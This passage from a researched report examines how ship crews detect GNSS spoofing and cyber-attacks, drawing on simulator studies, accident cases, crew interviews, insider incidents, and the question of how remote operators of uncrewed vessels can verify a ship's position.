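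Before the main study, Castro ran pilot tests with three teams of midshipmen. One team never detected the spoofing and kept using the ECDIS position in its reports to the end. Its members expressed the most trust in automation, and its ECDIS operator rated their own situational awareness (their grasp of what was happening around the ship) higher than the ECDIS operators in the two teams that noticed the spoofing rated theirs.

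None of these exercises had a comparison group, so they can't show what would make a crew more likely to notice. The experiment in *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026) compared seafarers who had been briefed on cyber threats beforehand with others who had a routine briefing. Each of the 61 certificated seafarers made a simulated transit of the Istanbul Strait, a narrow and winding waterway, and met a spoofing event at a set time.

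The cyber briefing helped on nearly every measure. Eye-tracking showed that officers who received it checked more independent sources and relied less on the main electronic display. EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, indicated greater vigilance (p = 0.027). These officers also reported more suspicion (p = 0.006) and more awareness that something was odd (p = 0.004). They had lower stress and workload and scored higher on an overall performance index (p < 0.001), and a larger share completed the passage safely.

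A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A low p-value is good evidence that the briefing had some effect, but a shipowner can't tell from it how many officers out of a hundred would notice spoofing, with or without the briefing.

This result also may not carry over to ordinary voyages. An officer who has just heard about spoofing in a briefing on cyber threats will naturally look for it during the next hour, but it's much less clear that the same officer would still be looking in the fourth month of a contract. The experiment is therefore better evidence of alertness just after a warning than of normal watchkeeping. It is still useful, because a master can give the same warning shortly before the ship enters waters known for interference.

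All simulator studies share a milder version of this problem. People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, whereas an officer at sea has usually had thousands of hours in which nothing did. This probably makes crews in simulators look better than crews at sea. Simulators can also make crews look worse. Castro points out that landmarks and the view from the bridge look different in the simulator than on a real ship, so teams that depend on looking outside are at a disadvantage.

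### A compass fault as a stand-in for an attack

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a study of an equipment fault rather than an attack. *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024) tested whether people would notice a slowly drifting gyrocompass. An autopilot steers by the gyrocompass, so the ship turns as the compass drifts. The heading display and radar use the same compass, so they still show the ordered course. This is quite similar to a slow spoofing attack, in which several displays agree because they share one false source.

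In Chan's first study, 50 cadets and junior officers each spent 20 minutes alone on the simulated bridge of a bulk carrier, with routine paperwork to do. Nine minutes in, the gyrocompass began to drift by 3 degrees a minute. There were several clues to the drift: the clouds moved across the windows, the magnetic compass clicked as the ship turned, nearby ships were not where they should have been, and a second gyrocompass showed the true heading.

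Only 16% of the participants reacted before the off-track alarm, which sounded nearly seven minutes after the drift began. Another 14% reacted after the alarm, and the remaining 70% did not react at all. Even among the second and third officers, half failed to react in time.

The second study had 60 participants, all with at least 12 months of watchkeeping experience. Each spent 30 minutes alone on the bridge of a large container ship, and the gyrocompass drifted by only 1 degree a minute. Before the exercise, half of them watched a five-minute video about behaviour, which covered situational awareness, complacency and the habit of accepting what an automated system shows. The other half watched a five-minute technical video on autopilots, ECDIS and radar.

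The fault was noticed by 15 of the 30 people who saw the behavioural video, but by only three of the 30 who saw the technical one. Nine of those 18 people noticed it before the off-track alarm. That is 15% of all participants, almost the same as in the first study. Only three of the 60 went through the full procedure for diagnosing the fault.

The difference between the two groups of viewers is large and would very rarely arise by chance. The finding has the same weakness as the Istanbul result, because people who have just watched a video on complacency are likely to be on guard against it. But those who had just watched the technical video did badly, so knowing how an autopilot works apparently doesn't make people doubt the one they are using.

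Chan also asked the participants afterwards about their ship's speed and heading, nearby traffic and the alarms they had heard. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly higher than those who had noticed it, though the difference was not statistically significant. So an officer can be well aware of the surrounding traffic and still not suspect that an instrument is wrong.

These results may not apply directly to spoofing. The satellite position was correct throughout, so in the second study the electronic chart showed the ship leaving its track. Spoofing would have hidden that clue. However, each participant stood watch alone, and a second person might have looked up from the paperwork and noticed the clouds.

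### Estimates from expert judgement

The experiments do not show how likely an ordinary merchant officer is to detect spoofing on a busy waterway. Kurt, Uflaz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of human reliability in detecting GPS spoofing on ECDIS*, estimate this human reliability at 0.674, which means that an officer would miss the spoofing about one time in three.

Kurt and colleagues call the 0.674 figure reliability, so the natural reading is that officers would miss about one attack in three. The label matters because their method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), calculates the probability of error, and reliability is one minus that probability. If 0.674 were the error probability, officers would miss about two attacks in three.

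On either reading, the number comes from a model. Nobody watched officers and counted how many attacks they missed. HEART begins with a standard error rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

P(error) = base rate × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

Here m is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate, and a is the raters' judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. Kurt and colleagues used a method called evidential reasoning to combine several raters' judgements.

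An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on those judgements. HEART's base error rate for a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention is 0.09. Unfamiliarity with a rare situation can multiply it by up to 17, and a weak signal among a lot of noise by up to 10. If the raters put unfamiliarity at 0.1 and the weak signal at 0.05, the estimated probability that the officer misses an attack is 0.09 × 2.6 × 1.45, or about 0.34. If they put unfamiliarity at 0.2, it rises to 0.09 × 4.2 × 1.45, or about 0.55.

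*Improvement of ship operator reliability* gives a much more reassuring estimate. It also relies on expert judgement, but it uses a different technique and puts the reliability of bridge officers during a GPS spoofing attack on a coastal passage at 0.974. That is an error rate of under 3%, about a twelfth of the rate that Kurt and colleagues imply. The two estimates are not exactly comparable, since one concerns the detection of spoofing and the other the officer's performance under attack. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that neither number should be relied on much when deciding how many people to keep on a bridge.

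### What happened in real accidents

The best-documented case of a crew trusting a false position resulted from an equipment fault, not an attack. In June 1995 the 174-metre cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that the cable between its GPS antenna and the bridge came loose soon after departure. The GPS unit switched to estimating the ship's position by dead reckoning, and nobody on the bridge noticed. The autopilot and the crew treated the estimate as a satellite position, and the error grew to 31 kilometres.

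The crew had several chances to notice that the position on the display was wrong. Near Nantucket they mistook one buoy for another and disregarded the absence of an expected buoy. A lookout then saw blue and white water ahead, but the crew still trusted the displayed position. The ship ran onto a shoal minutes later.

Manufacturers responded by making the loss of a satellite signal more obvious on the bridge, and a second receiver became standard. These changes help when a fault such as a loose cable cuts off the signal, but they do little against spoofing, in which the signal never disappears.

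The habit behind that accident persists. In 2023 the ferry *Marco Polo* gradually left its course off the coast of Sweden and ran aground while the captain and an officer relied on a faulty GPS. Again, there was no attacker. Both accidents show that a crew may trust a wrong position that looks right, and a crew under attack would see the same kind of error on its screen.

Recent accidents in waters with real spoofing are harder to interpret. The *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 at a spoofing hotspot that Raymaker and colleagues identified. Georgia Tech (2026) mapped the false positions to which the ship appeared to jump, and the map's caption states that they confused the navigators and caused the grounding. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, writes only that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after GPS spoofing.

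The grounding and the false positions are well established. The false positions plausibly caused the grounding, but a track of broadcast positions can't show what the officers were looking at, what they believed, or what else went wrong on the bridge. If the ship's position jumped around the chart as the map indicates, the crew probably realised that something was wrong. Their problem would then have been working out where the ship really was, which is different from the problem on the *Royal Majesty*.

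GeoGarage (2026) links the *Meghna Princess*, the *Adalynn* and the *Front Eagle* to interference as well. These links are weaker than findings about cause, because interference that affects most ships in an area will also affect those that have accidents for other reasons.

### How often crews face interference

Interference is now routine in some waters. In the Strait of Hormuz, it affected almost 1,000 ships a day in 2025, according to GPS World. *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026), from RICS, the professional body for surveyors, describes a dramatic escalation across the Gulf by March 2026. Trelleborg's *Navigating the invisible threat* reports that more than 1,100 ships were affected within 24 hours in early 2026, some of which appeared to be on land. Trelleborg sells equipment to the maritime industry, so it has an interest in the subject,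 but its figure is close to the one for 2025.

Accidents are rare relative to this exposure. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* mentions at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 that the mainstream media linked to interference. At the rate in the Strait of Hormuz, ships there would experience about 30,000 ship-days of interference in a month. Even if the true number of accidents were many times higher, nearly all of those days would have passed without an accident.

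The low accident rate does not show that crews nearly always notice interference. Much of the interference is easy to notice, either because it is jamming or because the spoofed position is on land. A ship in open water can also have a false position for hours without hitting anything. The low rate is reassuring about the interference that ships in the Gulf now meet, which is mostly not aimed at individual ships, but it gives little information about a careful attack on one ship.

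The Royal Institute of Navigation, a UK professional body, published a report on the problem in 2026. GPS World's *RIN report* describes survey data from more than 100 experts and 300 captains, and interviews with dozens of others. Shipping Telegraph gives a smaller number for the survey, 271 respondents, of whom 212 had experienced interference. Three quarters of respondents thought the situation was not improving. The institute's working group judged the effect on maritime safety to be very serious.

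This is good evidence that interference is a common and worrying part of the job, but it can't show how often crews fail to notice it. GPS World reported when the survey opened that it invited people who had experienced interference, so the share of respondents who had met it (78%, according to Shipping Telegraph) can't be applied to seafarers in general. More importantly, crews who never found out they had been spoofed would have had no reason to reply. The survey was anonymous, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation (2025), which may have made it easier for captains to admit the mistakes they knew about.

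### Why crews miss a false position

One reason is that the satellite position is nearly always right. An officer who stands eight hours of watch a day and compares the satellite position with a radar position every half hour makes 16 comparisons a day and nearly 3,000 in six months. On most routes, every one of them will confirm what the screen already showed, so it's natural to start skipping them. This tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable is usually called automation complacency. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had seen their GPS perform so well that explaining away a missing buoy seemed easier than doubting the position.

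People don't seem very aware of this in themselves. In a questionnaire for the Land's End exercise, only 12.5% of the cadets said they strongly trusted their navigation systems, and most of the rest said they trusted them slightly. They then followed a false position in the simulator for eight minutes. In the main study, Castro found no clear relationship between a team's answers about trust and its performance. Chan, however, found that people who noticed the compass fault expressed less trust in the automated systems they had trained with. They answered after the exercise, so noticing the fault may have lowered their trust, rather than lower trust helping them notice it.

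The problem is worse when displays agree, because several displays that depend on one instrument can look like independent evidence. In Chan's first study, the same 50 people also faced a rudder that stuck 7.5 degrees to one side. With the stuck rudder, the radar showed the ship turning, and 52% of the participants reacted before the alarm. With the drifting gyrocompass, the radar and the heading display both showed the ship going straight, and only 16% reacted before the alarm, although they had almost three minutes longer to do so. Other factors may explain part of the difference, since the stuck rudder took the ship off its track faster and that exercise took place in simulated darkness, which may have kept people more alert.

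Workload may not explain why some crews fail to notice deception. In Chan's first study, some people concentrated on the paperwork and failed to react as the ship went off course. In the second study, though, the amount of paperwork people completed had no significant relationship with whether they noticed. In the Istanbul experiment, the officers with the cyber briefing did better and reported less workload, but this could be because knowing what was happening made the transit less stressful.

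Too little work can be as harmful as too much. In 2018 the cargo ship *Priscilla* ran aground while a tired and bored officer kept watch alone at night. Chan's participants yawned, looked at their watches and checked their phones during exercises that lasted only 20 minutes.

The decline of manual position-fixing probably matters more than any of these. Bhatti and Humphreys note that an officer using a paper chart had to plot a new position at least once an hour, and as often as every three minutes in confined waters. Near the coast, the officer might take a bearing of a lighthouse or a radar range to a headland. Officers did this to find out where the ship was, but it would also have exposed a false satellite position. An electronic chart plots the position automatically, so the check now happens only if somebody decides to make it.

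The results in Lisbon fit this explanation. Two of Castro's six teams used visual fixes throughout, and only they scored above average on every measure of how well they kept to the route. Two others took fixes at the start but took them less often or stopped once the interference began. One of these teams took nine minutes to detect the spoofing. The remaining two hardly used visual fixes but still detected the spoofing within three minutes, so fixes are not the only way to notice it. The two best teams had also completed a full training programme only two months earlier, and six teams are too few to separate the effect of the fixes from that of the training.

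Seafarers disagree about how much of the old practice to keep. Many of the 16 maritime professionals whom Chan interviewed considered paper chartwork and celestial navigation outdated, and wanted more training time for simulators and critical thinking. If schools drop chartwork without replacing it, future officers may lose the skill that caught the drift off Land's End. But officers can keep that skill without paper charts. They can take a radar range and bearing and plot the result on an electronic chart, as the senior navigators did in that exercise, and a simulator is a good place to practise this.

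Most of this is likely to be harder for a crew on board an autonomous vessel. The software steers and does much of the lookout, so the crew have fewer reasons to handle the instruments and more hours in which nothing goes wrong. Chan's participants were in roughly this position, with an autopilot in control and little to do but watch, and most of them missed the fault.

### When crews do notice

Crews notice attacks more easily when they cause obvious failures. UK P&I Club's *GNSS disruption at sea*, guidance from a marine liability insurer, explains that crews usually recognise jamming because systems fail or fall back on dead reckoning, whereas during spoofing the alarms may stay silent and everything may appear to work. The teams in the Land's End exercise also faced an attack that locked the rudder hard over and the engine at full ahead on the way into Valencia, and every team, including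 the cadets, noticed within seconds.

Crews can also catch a quiet attack if they have something outside the system to compare it with. INTERTANKO, the association of independent tanker owners, describes a false ship that suddenly appeared on a tanker's AIS. It moved as a real ship would, and avoiding it would have taken the tanker into Iranian waters. The crew found no radar echo where the ship should have been, then looked through binoculars and saw nothing. The check required a clear view, a target close enough to see, and somebody who thought to look before altering course, but no special equipment and hardly any knowledge of cyber attacks.

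The senior navigators off Land's End used a radar technique called parallel indexing. The officer draws a line on the radar screen parallel to the planned course, at the distance where a fixed object, such as a headland, should pass. The headland's echo moves along this line while the ship is on its track and leaves it if the ship strays, whatever the satellite receiver shows. In the exercise, the echo stayed on the line while the position on the chart drifted east, so the ship was on its track and the position on the chart was wrong.

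This works only within radar range of a fixed object. Far from land, a crew must rely on the compass and speed log, which are subject to the same uncertainty about currents as the software's innovation test, or on the sun and stars, which few officers now use routinely. Bhatti and Humphreys warn that a subtle enough attack can stay consistent with celestial navigation too. A crew in mid-ocean may therefore do everything right and still not notice a slow drift until land comes into range, although there are usually fewer hazards to hit that far out.

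Experience helps, but the navigators who quickly caught the Land's End drift thought they could have missed it if it had been more gradual, if it had begun while they were busy changing course, or if the attacker had altered the radar image to match. They thought they would have missed it in traffic as heavy as that of the Malacca Strait.

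## What can people on board do beyond noticing, and what risks do they add?

An officer on board who suspects that the position on the chart is wrong can act at once, with tools that the attacker probably can't reach. The crew can fix the ship's position by eye, pull out a cable, or steer from beside the rudder machinery. But crews also plug in infected USB sticks, open malicious emails and occasionally work for the attacker, and armed boarders can take them hostage. A ship without a crew loses some of these benefits, but keeps others if a repair team can reach it in time.

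### Working without the screens

To take a visual bearing, an officer looks at a lighthouse through a sight on a compass and reads off its direction. This shows that the ship is somewhere on a line through the lighthouse. A bearing of a second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. A one-degree error in the bearing of a lighthouse six nautical miles away puts the line about 200 metres out, which is accurate enough for the officer to detect a false position a mile from the true one.

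Engineers can make similar checks by reading the pressure gauge on a pump or lowering a tape into a tank to measure the depth of the liquid. Malware that alters the control-room display doesn't affect the tape measurement, so this check could reveal a leak hidden by false stability data.

If the bridge loses control of the rudder, the crew can steer from the steering-gear room near the stern, where hydraulic machinery turns the rudder. One person stays on the bridge to keep a lookout and give orders by telephone. Another disconnects the remote control, works the hydraulic valves by hand and watches a pointer that shows the rudder's angle. International rules require crews to practise this at least every three months. Steering this way is slow, because the person turning the rudder can't see where the ship is going, and it takes people away from other work when the bridge is busiest.

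Isolating a network can be as simple as pulling out a cable, but somebody has to know which cable to pull and whether doing so will cut off equipment the crew still need. Disconnecting the network can stop an intruder's commands and keep malware from spreading, but it doesn't remove malware from computers that are already infected.

Kenney and Macdonald (2023), in *Shifting Tides, Rising Ransoms and Critical Decisions*, give the example of an infected ballast computer. Ships pump seawater into and out of ballast tanks to stay stable, so shutting down the computer halfway through could be more dangerous than letting the operation finish. The right choice depends on the weather, the traffic and the cargo, which a technician ashore may not know about. Kenney and Macdonald therefore argue that the crew must have the final say on anything that affects safe navigation.

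### A suspected false position, step by step

Erstad, Hopcraft and colleagues, in *CERP*, set out a Cyber Emergency Response Procedure, a flowchart that shipping companies can adapt for their crews. They developed it with a large offshore operator and a national coastal administration. In one of their scenarios, the officer on watch sees that the position on ECDIS doesn't match the visual and radar fixes. The response goes roughly as follows:

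1. The officer tells the master, who decides whether the ship is in immediate danger. If it is, the crew deal with the danger before they start on the flowchart.
2. The crew identify the system that seems to be at fault, in this case ECDIS.
3. They look for another way to do its job and isolate it if they can. They can't isolate ECDIS here, so the master orders position fixes by other methods and posts an extra lookout.
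4. They work through the troubleshooting checklist for ECDIS. It doesn't solve the problem, and they come to suspect the satellite receiver.
5. They start the flowchart again for the receiver, and its checklist doesn't help either.
6. The master switches to the backup receiver, and a team ashore helps to arrange a replacement for the first one. The ship carries on in a reduced mode.

The first three steps make sense whether the cause is a fault or an attack. The last step works only for a fault, which is the cause Erstad and colleagues assumed in this scenario. A crew that suspected spoofing would need to keep taking visual and radar fixes after the switch.

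The order of the steps depends on where the ship is. Suppose ransomware locks every screen on the bridge and the crew lose normal control of steering and propulsion. On the open sea, with no immediate danger, they could start the flowchart straight away. In a busy traffic lane, they would first take manual control, get clear and warn nearby ships by lights, horn and radio. If the ship has lost its electronic charts and has no up-to-date paper ones, the master may, at worst, have to make for an emergency harbour.

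Experienced operators commented on the flowchart, but Erstad and colleagues still wanted to test it with crews in workshops or simulators. People in the industry also told them that crews in real incidents often act independently of their checklists. The flowchart is of little use unless each company writes instructions for isolating each system on its own ships and operating it by hand.

### What mariners say they would do

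Many shipping companies don't seem to have written plans for responding to a cyber-attack. For *A Sea of Cyber Threats*, Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 officers, from third mates to captains, for about an hour each. They recruited most of the officers through the maritime website gCaptain or personal contacts, and nine had some military affiliation. Fourteen of the 21 said their ships had no such plan, and many had only a vague instruction to call the IT department. One chief mate pointed out that this left no plan for the 12 hours a day when he or she was unavailable.

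Calling IT may not help much either. A third engineer said the company's IT staff knew the ship's business network but not the ship itself, so the crew had to manage without their help. Some crews improvised by unplugging network cables, which one officer called rudimentary but quick. Sometimes the equipment prevented a sensible response. One officer's ECDIS showed the ship near Sicily when it was near Cyprus, and the officer couldn't correct the position manually.

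Eight of the ten officers who had experienced an attack lacked confidence that they could handle one. Of the 11 who hadn't, nine felt confident or unconcerned. The sample is small and not random, but the difference is a good reason to discount a crew's own opinion of how well it would cope.

In *Navigating Through Cyber Threats, A Maritime Navigator's Experience*, Erstad, Lund and Ostnes (2022) heard much the same from ten Norwegian navigators, who all had some experience of cyber threats but little or no training in dealing with them. They relied on unwritten rules and expected to find a solution when the time came. They also trusted their radar. Some doubted that anyone could hack it, though Basels and colleagues later hacked one on a real bridge network.

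*Batten the Hatches* gives the best account of what a crew would do in an incident. It reports interviews with 20 US military mariners, 15 affiliated with the Coast Guard, four with the Navy and one with the Marine Corps. Sixteen of them talked through three scenarios: GPS spoofing in clear weather, loss of propulsion control in heavy traffic, and failure of all electronic navigation in a congested channel at night.

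All but one would begin by making the ship safe, often by slowing down or heading for open water. Ten would get the anchor ready, ten would call for more people, nine would warn nearby ships, and 12 explicitly mentioned switching to backups. They would try to find out what was wrong only after this, with 15 looking for physical damage and ten rebooting the system. If they suspected an attack, they would call for specialists ashore.

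This order lets the crew keep the ship from running aground before they know whether they face a fault or an attack, but it also gives an attacker more time. An intruder who has caused a propulsion failure may keep access to the system while engineers look for a broken part. Rebooting may clear a fault, but it can also erase evidence from the computer's memory, and malware stored on the disk may start again.

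The interviews can't show what these mariners would do in a real emergency, and the researchers recruited half of them through professional connections. But their answers match long-standing navigation doctrine and the way they train. Thirteen of the 20 called their training for physical threats robust, while 17 called their cyber training absent, poor or a low priority. The researchers suggest adding a few simple cyber actions, such as isolating a subsystem and checking its inputs, to existing emergency drills. This seems more promising than a separate cyber plan, since crews already know the drills.

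### Do most incidents need the crew?

Axon and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing maritime cyber situational awareness* that over 75% of cyber incidents on ships required action by the crew. They credit this figure to an analysis by the security company CyberOwl in Kenney and Macdonald's report. Specialists ashore commonly told the crew how to contain the incident.

CyberOwl sells threat monitoring for ships. According to PortNews, it served over 500 vessels in 2024 and belongs to the DNV group. HFW, the law firm that worked on the reports with CyberOwl, quotes CyberOwl's chief executive as saying that the 2022 edition used evidence from the fleets it monitors. The 75% figure probably has a similar origin. If so, it describes incidents that CyberOwl detected on its customers' ships, and those customers may differ from other shipowners. CyberOwl has an interest in showing that ships need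 its help, but less of one in exaggerating the crew's share of the work.

A bigger problem is that "crew action" could mean anything from unplugging an infected laptop to taking over the steering. The figure also comes from ships that had a crew. A technician ashore will naturally ask someone on board such a ship to pull out a cable, but on a ship designed to sail without a crew, the technician might use a remotely operated switch instead. The figure is therefore fair evidence that today's ships depend on people on board to contain incidents, but much weaker evidence that every ship needs people on board for this.

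Most of the expertise is ashore already. In the survey for Kenney and Macdonald's report, 83% of respondents said their company's IT team would be involved in responding to an incident on a vessel. Too and colleagues note that 20% of respondents didn't know what they would have to do themselves. Better tools could bring some of this expertise on board. Too and colleagues built a display of a ship's systems that let people with no security background accurately detect simulated attacks.

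### What people bring aboard

In another of the CERP scenarios, someone on board creates a risk by charging an e-cigarette from a USB port on the control panel in the engine control room. The chief engineer walks in and sees it. The shore team then checks the systems remotely and finds no malware.

USB devices are a large part of the problem. JCtrans' *One in Five Shipping Companies Has Suffered Cyberattacks* gives CyberOwl's figures for more than 1,200 cases that CyberOwl handled in 2024. Malware spreading to ship systems caused 60% of them, and 77% of that malware arrived on removable media, including engineers' laptops. These figures imply that about 46% of all cases began with something a person plugged in. CyberOwl also produced the 75% figure, so anyone who cites that figure to argue for keeping a crew should take this one seriously too.

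Leaving the crew ashore would remove only some of these cases. Technicians would still come aboard in port to repair and update equipment, and 11 of the 21 officers whom Raymaker and colleagues interviewed were worried about such visitors. One officer had met contractors who wanted to plug their USB sticks into the ship's printers. A crew can refuse such requests or watch the contractors, but if no crew were aboard, the owner would have to send someone to do this.

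Some of the rules are hard to follow. One officer was trained not to put flash drives in company computers, but the ship then ordered flash drives because the work required them. Crews change often, so some crew members tape the password under the keyboard for the next person. On one ship, the crew found ways around locked USB ports because they didn't understand why the ports were locked.

Ten of the officers worried about phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password or plant malware. Ships do most of their business by email, and one officer described receiving hundreds of messages a day. An uncrewed ship has nobody on board to open a phishing email, but the people who run it from shore could still open one.

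People on board also install things they shouldn't, often for understandable reasons. A civilian specialist in *Batten the Hatches* described crews who had the equipment to get a ship running but weren't allowed to install it under cyber policy. They would ask the specialist to look away while they installed it. Raymaker and colleagues mention a US Navy chief who lost rank over an improperly installed Starlink satellite internet terminal. An unauthorized repair or internet connection can give intruders a way into the ship's systems that its security team doesn't know about.

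### Crew members who work against the ship

In December 2025, French police arrested a Latvian crew member of the Italian ferry *Fantastic* in the port of Sète. They suspected him of infecting the ferry's computers with malware that could give an outsider remote access. The operator, GNV, said it had neutralised the attempt and that there had been no consequences.

Zazoom's *Quattro anni al marinaio lettone che aveva tentato di hackerare i computer* (2026), relaying the Italian news site Linkiesta, reports that a Latvian sailor was sentenced to four years and four months for taking part in an attempt to gain unauthorised access to the computers of a GNV passenger ship. This is almost certainly the same case, since the nationality, company and offence all match. The conviction is good evidence that a crew member can take part in an attack, but because it was for attempted access, it doesn't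 establish that anyone could have steered the ferry remotely.

A crew can also do harm without touching a computer. The Maritime Executive's *Finland Jails Captain and Boatswain for “Intentional” Anchor Dragging* (2026) reports that a court in Helsinki found two men from the cargo ship *Fitburg*, its captain and its boatswain, guilty in a case about damage to two telecommunications cables on the seabed. Colleagues may normally notice and object when a crew member does something harmful, but this protection is weaker when that person is the captain, whose orders they expect to follow. Somebody ashore with independent data on the ship's speed and track might notice a dragging anchor, but would still need a way to intervene.

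Attackers can coerce a loyal crew member into acting as their insider. Armed boarders can demand a password or order an officer to change course, and an intelligence service can threaten an officer's family. Taking people off the ship protects them from boarders, but a remote operator with access to several ships may be a more attractive target for blackmail.

### Boarders, hostages and captured drones

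Crews take physical attack more seriously than digital attack. When Raymaker and colleagues asked 21 officers about security, all of them mentioned physical threats such as piracy, but only three mentioned cyber threats. One captain had been through three piracy attempts. Another described sailing without lights off Africa, against the usual rules, to make the ship harder to find.

A crew that sees a small boat coming can speed up, alter course, turn on fire hoses and call for help. On some ships they can retreat to a citadel, a strong room with its own communications, and wait for a navy to arrive. Merchant crews are normally unarmed, though, so they can do little once armed boarders reach them.

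Attackers who seize a crewed ship can use the crew as bargaining leverage. In November 2023, Houthi forces landed by helicopter on the car carrier *Galaxy Leader* in the Red Sea and held its 25 crew members until January 2025. Hostages also make it much harder for a navy to retake a ship by force.

Iran's seizures of US Navy craft allow a rough comparison between crewed and uncrewed vessels. In January 2016, Iran captured two small navy boats with ten sailors aboard and held the sailors overnight. *Batten the Hatches* notes widespread speculation that GPS spoofing had led the boats into Iranian waters, but the navy's investigation blamed poor planning and navigation. In 2022, Iran seized three Saildrones, uncrewed sailing craft about seven metres long that the navy was using for surveillance.

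An Iranian ship took the first Saildrone in tow in the Gulf in late August. An American patrol ship and a helicopter responded, and the Iranians let it go about four hours later. A few days afterwards, an Iranian frigate picked up two more in the Red Sea and returned them the next day, after two American destroyers intervened. US officials said cameras were missing from the returned Saildrones.

The Saildrones had no crew, so nobody was in danger, Iran had no prisoners to parade or exchange, and the United States lost little apart from the cameras. But there was also nobody on board to resist, and the navy got the craft back because it had warships nearby, which a commercial operator usually wouldn't have. Governments are plausibly also more willing to seize a vessel without a crew, since they risk less of a crisis, although three small drones in one week are weak evidence for this. They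 are also a poor guide to what would happen to a large cargo ship, which is much harder to take away and much more valuable.

A ship designed without a bridge or local controls might be harder for pirates to steer, but they could still disable it, tow it or demand money for the cargo. The missing controls would also be a serious problem for a friendly team that came aboard after a cyber-attack.

### When somebody only has to get there

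Such teams already exist. *US Coast Guard and FBI board oil tanker to investigate cyber attack* (Cluley, 2026) describes one team's work on the supertanker *VL Prosperity*, which left Egypt for Texas on 1 August 2026 with about 2.3 million barrels of crude oil. A week later, as the ship passed through the Strait of Gibraltar, hackers allegedly interfered with its fuel systems and engine speed and cut its communications for 30 hours. About two weeks after that, a team from the Coast Guard and the FBI boarded it in the Gulf of Mexico and spent four days investigating and helping the crew to clear its systems.

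The severity of the attack is unclear. Greig (2026), in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*, attributes the report of lost communications to Mehr, a government-backed Iranian outlet, and the Coast Guard said it had no reports of operational disruption. But gCaptain's *Authorities Investigating Cyber Breaches Aboard Two U.S.-Bound Ships* (2026) reports that Coast Guard and FBI personnel boarded two commercial vessels in the Gulf of Mexico that month after signs that hackers had broken into their networks.

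The specialists could wait two weeks because a crew was running the tanker. If the report of lost communications is right, a remotely operated ship in its place would have spent 30 hours near one of the busiest straits in the world with nobody in control.

Whether a job needs people on board depends on how long the ship can safely wait. A ship at 15 knots reaches a shoal two nautical miles ahead in eight minutes. A helicopter flying at 120 knots from a base 100 miles away needs 50 minutes after takeoff. Steering by hand, taking a visual fix near the coast and deciding whether to stop a ballast operation are therefore jobs for people already aboard. A ship drifting at two knots in mid-ocean, 500 miles from the nearest hazard, has more than ten days. That could be enough time for a team to arrive by sea, replace a receiver, restore computers from clean copies and look for malware.

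Isolating a network falls in between. It may have to happen within minutes, but it doesn't always require a person on board, because a ship could have a switch that disconnects its network automatically or on command from shore. The switch would have to work even when an intruder controls everything else on that network, and somebody would have to accept the risk that a false alarm cuts the ship off. Having a crew member unplug the network cable is simpler, as long as they know which cable it is.

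An engineer sent to an uncrewed ship may be unable to board. Heavy seas can make it impossible to climb aboard, and there would be no crew to rig a ladder, as they normally do for pilots. The ship would need a safe way up, emergency power and lighting, spare parts, and local controls that the engineer can use. It would also need locks that keep pirates out but let the engineer in, even after an attack on the ship's computers.

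## Can a remote operator verify what the vessel is doing?

A remote operator can verify what a vessel is doing only if some information reaches shore by a route that an attacker doesn't control. An officer on the bridge can look out of the window, but nearly everything on a remote operator's screen comes from the ship's own sensors, computers and data link. Risk analysts have paid little attention to this dependence. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two studies explicitly addressed communication with a remote operations centre.

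### One false position on its way to shore

Suppose a small uncrewed container ship is heading north along a coast. A spoofer has slowly pushed it 600 metres west of its planned track, but the electronic chart (ECDIS) still shows it on the track. The ship broadcasts the same false position over AIS. Its communication computer combines the position with the heading, speed and engine data, encrypts them and sends them to the shore control centre, where software decrypts them and draws the ship on its planned track.

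A careful operator might check the ship's position against another source. A public ship-tracking website would also show the ship on its track, because the website collects AIS broadcasts. Switching to the backup data link would not change the position either. All three displays show the same position because they depend on the same spoofed receiver.

The table shows which sources would help against this attack and against two others.

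| What the operator consults | False satellite signal | Malware on the ship's network | Intruder in the remote operations centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sent by the ship | Repeats the error | May be false | May be false |
| AIS on a public website | Repeats the error | Depends on which receiver feeds the AIS | Independent, if viewed on a separate device |
| Second data link | Repeats the error | Repeats the error | Doesn't help |
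| Depth and compass heading | Independent | May be false | May be false |
| Unprocessed camera images | Independent | May be false | May be false |
| Radar on shore | Independent | Independent | Independent, if reported by telephone |
| Separately powered tracker | Repeats the error if it uses satellite navigation | Independent | Independent, if viewed on a separate device |

The forward camera could expose the spoofing in this example. If the chart shows a lighthouse three nautical miles dead ahead, the real lighthouse will appear about six degrees to the right in the image. This check requires an unprocessed image. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes immersive 3D displays that let operators explore a ship's surroundings. If software builds such a scene from the chart and the satellite position, it will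 draw the lighthouse dead ahead, where the operator expects it.

Shore radar is the strongest check in the table because it measures the ship from outside. Many busy waters have a vessel traffic service, a shore station that monitors shipping by radar, and the operator can telephone it for the ship's range and bearing. The operator should ask specifically for the radar measurement, since the station also receives AIS and might otherwise repeat the false position from it. Far from land, there is usually no station to call.

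A separate tracker is useful against malware because it has its own power, receiver and transmitter. A spoofer near the ship will probably deceive the tracker too, unless the tracker finds its position without satellite navigation. The second link mainly protects against someone jamming or tampering with the first.

### Authentic, true and sensible

The operator has to check separately whether a message came from the ship unaltered, whether its content is accurate, and whether the vessel's decision is a good one. An authentic message can still contain false information, and the ship can respond sensibly to a false message.

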